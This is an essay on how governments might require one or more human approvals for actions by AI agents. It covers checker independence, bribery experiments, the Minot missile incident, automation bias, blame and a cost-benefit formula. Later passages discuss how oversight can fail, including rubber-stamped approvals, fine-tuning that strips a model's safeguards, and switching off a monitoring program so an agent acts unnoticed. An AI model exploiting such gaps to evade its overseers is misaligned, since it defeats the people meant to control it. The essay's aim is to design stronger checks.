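An approval panel should be judged by how many bad requests the whole group stops. Assuming the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, two checkers who rely on each other and catch 60 percent each will together miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) and stop 84 percent. One careful checker who catches 90 percent would do better. Each member of the pair would have to catch about 68 percent to match that. If both stayed as careful as the single checker, they would stop 99 percent.

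Two checkers often miss the same errors because they read the same file. Suppose 8 percent of errors can't be seen in the file, perhaps because the agent left out a document. If each checker catches 90 percent of all errors, together they catch only 92 percent. The second checker adds two percentage points, instead of the nine it would add if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Rule | Each checker catches | Bad requests stopped |
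|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90% | 90% |
| Two of two, relying on each other | 60% | 84% |
| Two of two, with a shared blind spot | 90% | 92% |
| Two of two, independent | 90% | 99% |
| Three of five, relying on each other | 60% | 68% |
| Three of five, independent | 90% | 99% |

The three-of-five rule works poorly when members are careless because one attentive official cannot block a request. Three of the five have to notice the error and refuse. The extra members who make such a panel fast in a crisis also make it easier to find three people who will sign a bad request.

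### Two officials and one bribe

The arithmetic depends on checkers wanting to stop bad requests. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve a transaction, on the theory that two officials are harder to corrupt than one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this theory with 192 participants in Munich.

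In each of ten rounds, a player acting as a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the firm a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and took 24 from other participants or a charity. In some sessions two officials had to agree. They chose separately, then saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the deal.

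Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official. With two officials, the rate was 47 percent when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. If the officials had decided independently and each agreed a quarter of the time, about 6 percent of deals would have gone through. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at recognizing that cooperating with the firm was profitable over ten rounds, and that the profit motive crowded out concern for others in their messages.

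In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption among groups than individuals, whether the groups offered or received bribes. The participants were students in Germany and China, 504 of whom appear in Li, Bühren and Frank's dataset, *Converted data* (2015).

A 2018 experiment by Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch gave a different result. They put the second person on the briber's side instead of the official's, so two bribers had to agree before paying a bribe. The requirement made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that these bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the groups in the other experiments could.

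Horten tested whether talking explained the difference by letting some pairs of officials chat for 30 seconds before deciding. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes either way, but the chat made pairs more likely to give the same answer. Without it, both officials accepted 25 percent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With it, both accepted 41 percent of the time and both refused 38 percent of the time. The evidence is weak because Horten's study was a student seminar paper with 177 participants who played for snacks, but it fits the larger experiments.

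Whether officials would behave like this is uncertain. Students in a laboratory don't risk losing a job or pension, or going to prison, and Schikora avoided mentioning bribery in the instructions. Vivi Alatas and colleagues reported in 2009 that Indonesian public servants tolerated corruption less than Indonesian students did when both groups played the same game. But real co-signers may have worked together for years, which gives them far more chance to reach an understanding than the students had in a minute of anonymous messages. The experiments also concern money, whereas an official who approves an abusive surveillance request is more likely to want a promotion or to share the minister's aims. Independence probably still matters outside the laboratory, because a second signature adds little if the second signatory has already agreed to go along with the first.

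### Skipped checks at Minot

Even people who handle nuclear weapons can come to treat checks as somebody else's job. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected twelve cruise missiles from a bunker. A B-52 bomber was to fly them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, as part of a programme to retire them. The missiles hung in two sets of six, one with dummy warheads and the other still with nuclear ones, because the crew had used an out-of-date schedule.

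Investigators later identified several points at which somebody should have noticed:

- the crew in the bunker did not properly inspect the missiles, which had small windows through which the warhead type was visible;
- the crew that towed them away did not verify what they carried;
- the control centre did not look up the missiles' status when the towing crew called;
- a member of the bomber's crew inspected only one of the two sets, the harmless one.

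The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew about 1,400 miles, and waited for hours at Barksdale before a crew there discovered the warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing. Each person had a reason to expect dummies, since the base had already shipped many such missiles safely and earlier crews had supposedly checked these. Whatever each person actually thought, the four apparent safeguards provided almost no protection.

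The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned of this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on security at nuclear sites. He argues that adding safeguards can make a system less safe in three ways. A new part can cause failures, as in 1966, when a metal plate that engineers had added for safety broke loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt. People may work less carefully because they trust the backup. And managers who feel protected may take greater risks, such as running a system faster. Each extra human guard might also be a traitor, like the two bodyguards who murdered Indira Gandhi in 1984.

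Sagan does not claim that backups always do harm. Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers found that overlapping checks worked well among crews who trained constantly and felt free to challenge one another. An AI panel whose members rarely meet and approve hundreds of requests a week would be more like Minot. Sagan's last problem could also arise if ministers gave an agent wider powers because three people now had to sign.

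### Approving what an AI recommends

If an AI agent prepares the request, all the human approvers start from the same recommendation. A wrong recommendation can sway them all towards the same mistake, even if they are experts, so their approvals are not independent checks. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

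As AI agents make fewer errors, the officials who check them may miss a larger share of those errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An official whose agent is right 999 times in 1,000 has even less reason to expect an error in the next request.

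Everyday use shows signs of this. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. In February it had reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can be sensible for writing software, but it is less suitable for arrests or air strikes, where the harm may be the first visible sign of trouble.

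In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that during the war in Gaza they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target that a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied that AI identified its targets and said that analysts examined each one independently. If the officers' account is right, adding a second officer who also spent 20 seconds on each target would have changed little.

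### Finding the person at fault

When such an approval goes wrong, the number of people involved makes it hard to say who is to blame. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the "problem of many hands". He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, because neither takes account of what particular people did. He asked instead whether each person's act or omission helped cause the result, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

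A k-of-n rule makes it harder to say who caused a request to pass. If three approvals are enough and four officials approve, each can truthfully say that the request would have passed without that official's approval. Legal theorists respond by asking whether a given approval was a necessary part of some group of approvals large enough to pass the request. Each of the four approvals was a necessary part of a group of three, so all four officials contributed.

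In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think Thompson gave up too quickly on finding responsible individuals. They distinguish cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The frozen accounts are probably a case of the second kind. One official should have checked the company's identity, another the legal grounds, and a manager should have given them both more than five minutes. Investigators can reach that conclusion only if the record shows who was supposed to check what.

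Without such a record, people tend to blame whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible for all of it.

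According to a newspaper column on Memex, another of Elish's cases is the safety driver in an Uber test car. The car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a dull monitoring task of the kind people predictably fail at.

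Blame does not always fall that way. After the Minot flight, the Air Force relieved four commanders and removed dozens of airmen from nuclear work. The following June, the defense secretary forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general over the service's handling of nuclear equipment. Who commands whom is fairly clear in a military hierarchy, but it would not be on a panel drawn from several departments, with a private company supplying the agent.

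In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe while shifting responsibility away from the agencies and companies behind it. An extra signature on an AI agent's request could have the same effects.

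### How to make each signature count

The most direct remedy for the problem of many hands is to name one owner for each action and give each checker a separate question. The owner answers for the whole decision to freeze the accounts. An analyst confirms only that the agent has the right company, and a lawyer confirms only that the law allows the freeze, so neither can assume that the other has done their work. Some problems may fall outside both questions, and the owner has to be responsible for those too. The owner must also be able to cancel the action and change the agent's settings. Otherwise the owner becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for an action they could not control. Thompson (2017) returned to many hands as a problem of design in *Designing Responsibility*, and someone should likewise answer for the design of the approval process.

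Written reasons help investigators and may make approvers more careful, because each approver has to make a claim that others can check. But they take time to write, and an official can now have an AI model write a convincing paragraph about a file he has not opened. Approvers would find it harder to rely on a stock phrase if they had to give the strongest fact against the request, although a model could supply that fact too. Random interviews, in which an auditor asks an approver to explain a recent decision from memory, would expose some approvers who had not read the file.

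Officials should also vote before they see anyone else's vote, so that the first vote doesn't influence the next. Schikora's officials began this way, but they could then compare answers and change them. A better procedure would keep each official's first vote in the log even if they later change it. The officials could still talk after voting, since one may have noticed something the others missed.

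Discussion can help a panel that needs three of five approvals stop many more errors. If each member independently catches 60 percent of errors, at least three members will refuse, and so block the action, only 68 percent of the time, but at least one will catch the error 99 percent of the time. A first refusal with written reasons should therefore pause the action until the other members have read them. The pause should be short to prevent obstruction, and in an emergency it may have to last only minutes.

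Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether officials read the requests they approve. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags. An auditor could add false requests to the approval queue, with a safeguard to stop the agent from carrying them out. An official who catches 90 percent of errors would find at least 16 of 20 planted errors about 96 percent of the time, while one who catches 60 percent would do so only about 5 percent of the time. The tests also make errors less rare, which should help with the inattention that Wolfe found. But the planted errors must resemble real ones, or officials will learn to recognise the tests and ignore everything else.

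Planted errors test officials' attention but reveal little about their loyalty, since two officials who have agreed to approve a minister's unlawful request could still catch every error. Changing the pairs regularly is a better defence against collusion. In Schikora's experiment, partners stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust. Klaus Abbink found in a 2004 experiment that bribery fell substantially when officials rotated. An agency could draw each request's approvers at random from a pool of trained people and tell them who their partners were only after they had voted.

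## Which government AI actions should need more than one approval?

Approvers are more likely to read requests carefully if few requests reach them, so a government has to choose which AI actions are worth their time. Choosing by subject, such as defence or policing, works badly, because the same police agent may transcribe an interview in the morning and pick out a suspect in the afternoon. Five properties of the action itself are a better guide:

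- **Reversibility:** whether staff can undo the action and its consequences. An agency can repay a benefit, but it can't give back a home that a family lost in the meantime.
- **Speed:** whether the harm comes before anyone reading the log could step in.
- **Reach:** how many people the action affects, counting similar actions together.
- **Entrenchment:** whether it could help those in power to stay there, for example by weakening opponents, elections or the bodies that check them.
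- **Later correction:** whether courts or voters could still put things right, which they can do only if they find out.

Some organisations already use parts of this test. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions among its risk factors, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. One of its case studies is Dayos, a software company that sorted its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. An agent handles 60 percent of the requests alone, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent, and it may not handle the last 10 percent, which include security changes. A help desk is a much easier case than a government, but most government requests may be just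 as routine.

Canada's federal government scores its automated decision systems with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool has 65 questions about risk, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible, and the answers place each system at one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before an amendment in June 2025, required no special approval at the two lower levels. A system at the third level needed approval from the department's deputy head, and one at the fourth needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability.

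Adding up points has drawbacks. Departments using the Canadian tool are instructed to choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer, so knowing less about a system makes it look safer. The tool also deducts 15 percent from the risk score if a department has good enough safeguards, which could lower a system's score from 80 percent to 68 and its level from the fourth to the third. A total can also hide one extreme answer. For example, an agent that helped a president arrest six judges would directly affect very few people, which could keep its total low. Neither country's guidance lists entrenchment as a risk factor, probably because both were written for everyday decisions.

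Separate thresholds would work better than a total score for deciding which actions need joint approval. An action that could entrench those in power should need another branch's consent, even if it looks mild in every other respect. An action that staff cannot undo should need approval from at least two officials if its harm is fast or widespread. If staff can undo both the action and its effects, logging it is usually enough.

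### What an approval has to be worth

Let a be the share of requests that are abusive, c the share of those that approvers catch, and H the harm each would do. Let D be the cost of delaying a legitimate request, f the chance that approvers wrongly refuse it, and B the benefit lost if they do. Prior approval pays when:

a × c × H > (1 − a) × (D + f × B)

The left side is the average harm avoided per request, and the right side is the average loss to legitimate government. Suppose one request in 1,000 is abusive, approvers catch half of those, each delay does 10 units of harm, and approvers wrongly refuse 5 percent of sound requests, each worth 100 units. The right side is then about 15. Approval is worthwhile if an abusive action does 100,000 units of harm, which makes the left side 50, but not if it does 1,000, which makes the left side 0.5. The break-even harm is about 30,000 units.

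H should include only the harm that later review could not prevent or repair. It is therefore smaller when staff can undo an action or courts can correct it, and larger when the action takes effect quickly, reaches many people or entrenches a government.

The formula can also help decide how many approvals to require. Suppose all the approvers must agree, each independently catches half of the abuse that gets past the others, and each imposes a cost of about 15. With H at 100,000, each additional approval is worth less than the one before:

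| Approval | Share of all abuse it stops | Harm avoided per request | Worth its cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50 | Yes |
| Second | 25% | 25 | Yes |
| Third | 12.5% | 12.5 | No |

If the second approver reads the same incomplete file as the first and raises the chance of catching a mistake by only two percentage points, the second approval prevents only 2 units of expected harm and is not worth having.

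Agencies can estimate the drawbacks of requiring extra approvals by timing the delays and asking an independent reviewer how many refusals were mistaken. They can also learn something about c by tracking, as IMDA suggests, how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and very fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. But agencies cannot tell from these figures how an approver would treat an abusive order from his own superior.

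Nobody can measure the likelihood of abuse (a), because officials hide abuse and because it depends on who will govern in future. There is also no agreed value for the harm (H) of something like a stolen election. An agency that entered zero for everything it could not measure would conclude that no check was ever worthwhile.

Years without a known abuse are also weak evidence. Suppose a country has 49 years of honest government and one year in which 5 percent of requests are abusive. If the number of requests is the same every year, an average of one request in 1,000 is abusive, as in the example above, but an auditor would find no abuse in the 49 honest years. If the bad government also filled the approvers' posts with loyalists, c might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in the year when all the abuse occurs. The harm avoided would then average 10 per request, less than the cost. So the approvers' independence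 can matter more than their number.

A legislature can still use the formula by asking how common abuse would have to be for approval to be worthwhile. With the same costs and catch rate, the threshold is about 3 requests in 10,000 when H is 100,000, and about 3 in 100 when H is 1,000. People can sensibly debate whether those rates are plausible. The formula also leaves out deterrence, although some officials will never make an abusive request if a colleague has to see it.

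Critics of extra procedure think government is already too slow to use AI. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that federal agencies must adopt it faster and blames dysfunctional procurement for the delay. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* treats slow adoption and unsafe adoption as separate dangers and favours measures that reduce both, such as hiring technical experts. In its policy post, Forethought concedes that rules may slow adoption and prefers safeguards that do not significantly reduce what government can do with AI. Its report on coups also favours restraint, because a leader who wants more power can more easily remove rules that are burdensome and overcautious. A rule that requires more than one approval for only a few dangerous actions may therefore last longer than a broader one.

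It is harder to say which delays protect anyone. In their Lawfare research agenda, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter ask when friction from human decision-making is essential to liberty, and whether AI could improve government without removing useful friction. They leave both questions open, but the five properties suggest part of an answer. Friction matters most when victims could get no remedy afterwards and the person causing the delay has a real chance to refuse. A clerk who must open a file on a named critic of the government has that chance, but a queue at a permit office gives it to nobody. However, a legislature can only require approval for dangers it has thought of, and human staff sometimes refuse orders that nobody foresaw.

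### The functions O'Keefe would protect

O'Keefe suggests protecting criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. He looks for functions that pose a significant risk to the constitutional order and for which remedies after the fact are limited. He does not claim that the list is complete.

O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines information the government already holds or can lawfully obtain, such as intelligence, public camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. He expects that it would find thousands of crimes nobody had noticed, which could be valuable. But a malicious government could use it to examine all its opponents and none of its friends, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them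 out.

The list fits the tests for entrenchment and later correction well, but it leaves out some actions that do badly on the other tests. For example, it omits stopping the benefits of 100,000 people, since that is not a criminal investigation, and attacking a foreign network, which is not a domestic deployment. The list also covers harmless work within the four functions, such as transcribing interviews, unless an exemption applies.

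O'Keefe would exempt narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, because it is unlikely to displace many civil servants, though he accepts that it carries serious risks. That reasoning supports exempting a transcription tool but not face recognition, which can identify everyone at a protest without replacing any officials. An exemption based on reach and entrenchment would cover the transcription tool but not face recognition.

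His other exemption covers development and testing, and Canada's directive similarly excludes systems in test environments. An agency could abuse this exemption by calling a live operation a pilot, but O'Keefe thinks drafters can manage the definition. The exemption could end when a result about a real person reaches an official who can act on it. Researchers could then test a system on old cases or invented records, but giving a detective its list of suspects would count as use.

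### Six actions compared

The levels below are judgements, and a reasonable person could move most of them up or down by one.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Speed of harm | Reach | Entrenchment | Later correction | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an infected network | Usually | Minutes | One agency | Low | Easy | Logging |
| Route disaster supplies | Partly | Hours | A region | Low | Partial | Logging, with daily publication |
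| Stop benefits in bulk | The payments, but not the hardship | Days | Thousands | Medium | Slow | Second signature |
| Search combined records | No | Immediate but hidden | Potentially everyone | High | Poor | Consent of another branch |
| Strike a foreign network | Rarely | Seconds or minutes | Hard to predict | Low if the target is really foreign | Poor | k-of-n rule, with notice to Congress |
| Remove a model's safeguards | Not once someone has copied it | Delayed, then fast | Everyone its agents affect | High | Poor | k-of-n rule for research, consent of another branch for use |

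**Isolating an infected network.** An agent should be able to isolate a network that appears infected without waiting for approval, because malicious software can spread within minutes and staff can reconnect the network the next day if it proves clean. The main objection is that isolation can be dangerous. Ambulance dispatchers may depend on the network, or an official may invent an infection to disconnect an election office. The permission should therefore cover only the executive's ordinary office networks and expire after a day unless a named official renews it.

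**Routing disaster supplies.** Delay does far more harm here. If D in the formula is 1,000 instead of 10, an abusive action would have to do about 2 million in harm before the extra approval was worth the delay. One official should set the priorities, and the agent should then send out lorries without asking again. It should not sign large supply contracts alone, because the obligations they create are hard to undo. A president could still direct water to districts that voted for him, and a court ruling would come too late for people who had already gone without. Publishing each day what every district requested and received would expose such favouritism while there was still time to correct it.

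**Stopping benefits in bulk** should require a second official to check a random sample of cases before signing. Suppose an agent marks 100,000 people as ineligible and is right about 95 percent of them. If it stops all the payments, 5,000 people wrongly lose income, and some may miss their rent before an appeal succeeds. At that error rate, a sample of 100 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one mistake. If benefits average $30 a day and checking takes two days, the government would pay $5.7 million to the 95,000 people who are not entitled to it, but that cost seems acceptable when thousands of others could lose their homes. The rule should count everyone affected over a month, or officials will split a large cut into batches just below the threshold.

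**Searching combined records.** Congress should have to authorise by statute any AI system that searches combined government records, and a judge should approve each search aimed at a particular person. An official cannot unlearn what a search reveals, and people who never hear of the search cannot challenge it. Agencies should need these approvals even if they may already read most of the records separately, because one profile of a person's movements, debts and friends reveals much more than separate files do. An emergency exception could cover cases such as a missing child, where going to court would take too long. A search of the whole population for unknown suspects is a harder problem, because a judge would have no particular person to consider. The statute itself would have to specify which crimes justify such a search and which records it may use.

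**Striking a foreign network.** An attack may spread beyond its target or provoke retaliation, and a court is unlikely to review it in time. Three members of a panel of five senior officers and officials could approve the plan, or the conditions under which an AI agent may carry it out. One of them should verify that the target is foreign. The Lawfare scholars warn that government agents could act online without revealing whom they work for, for example to hack a rival politician. Access to an enemy's network can disappear overnight, but approving the plan while specialists are still preparing the attack would avoid most of the delay. Blocking an incoming attack at home would not need the panel's approval. Congress could also rule out some kinds of target by law. Some critics would want it to vote on every strike, since a strike could start a war, but that would be too slow and too public.

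**Removing a model's safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others. Removing these safeguards can affect everything that agents using the model do afterwards, so an official able to do this alone could bypass many of the other approvals. Forethought suggests logging all access to models without guardrails, requiring permission from several people, or never training such models. For research, three of five approvers could be enough if at least one came from outside the team. Using the altered model in one of O'Keefe's protected functions should need new consent from Congress.

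Researchers have a strong objection to this last rule, because technical staff often fine-tune models, meaning they train existing models further. Legitimate work may also require fewer safeguards, since a defender has to find a weakness before fixing it. But Forethought acknowledges that fine-tuning can create a version that no longer follows its original rules. Ordinary fine-tuning in a closed test environment should therefore need only a log, while deliberately removing safeguards or moving a changed model into use should need approval. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Governments could set their computers to run only models whose fingerprints the approvers had accepted. The fingerprint would show that someone had changed the model, but staff would still have to test whether the change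 was dangerous.

### One person to stop, several to start

A common rule for dangerous systems is that one person may stop or restrict them, but several must agree to start or expand them. IMDA describes a similar arrangement in which an agent needs approval for significant steps and a person can pause it at any time. The rule makes sense when a mistaken pause wastes a little time but a mistaken start does lasting harm.

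Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that an agent is misbehaving. Leaving it on for an hour does harm R if he is right, and stopping it for an hour does harm S if he is wrong. Stopping is better when:

p × R > (1 − p) × S

For an agent that searches private records, R might be 100 and S only 1, so a suspicion of just over 1 percent would justify stopping it. For an agent that balances a power grid, S might be 1,000. If R is still 100, the official should be at least 91 percent sure before stopping it.

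Giving more people the power to stop an agent also makes a mistaken stop more likely. If each of five people wrongly stops it in 1 percent of months, independently of the others, a mistaken stop happens in about 5 percent of months. With fifty people, it happens in about 40 percent. A hostile government could also switch off an air-defence agent by stealing just one person's credentials, and the defenders would then need several signatures to restart it.

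Where stopping is dangerous, the one-person stop should switch the system to a safer mode, and only a complete shutdown would need two people. A grid agent, for example, could hand control to human operators or return to its last approved settings. Canada's directive requires plans for running higher-impact services when an automated system is unavailable, and IMDA warns that staff can lose the skills they would need to do so. Regular drills would show whether the operators could take over. If no safer mode exists, one person's stop could lapse after a few minutes unless a second person confirmed it.

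The rule must also account for the effects of stopping an agent. Switching off the agent that pays benefits would cut off thousands of people at once, so it should need the same second signature as stopping the benefits directly. Switching off a program that monitors another agent lets that agent do more unnoticed. The usual rule should be reversed for an AI agent that audits the government's own spending. One official should be able to start an inquiry, but several should have to agree to stop it.
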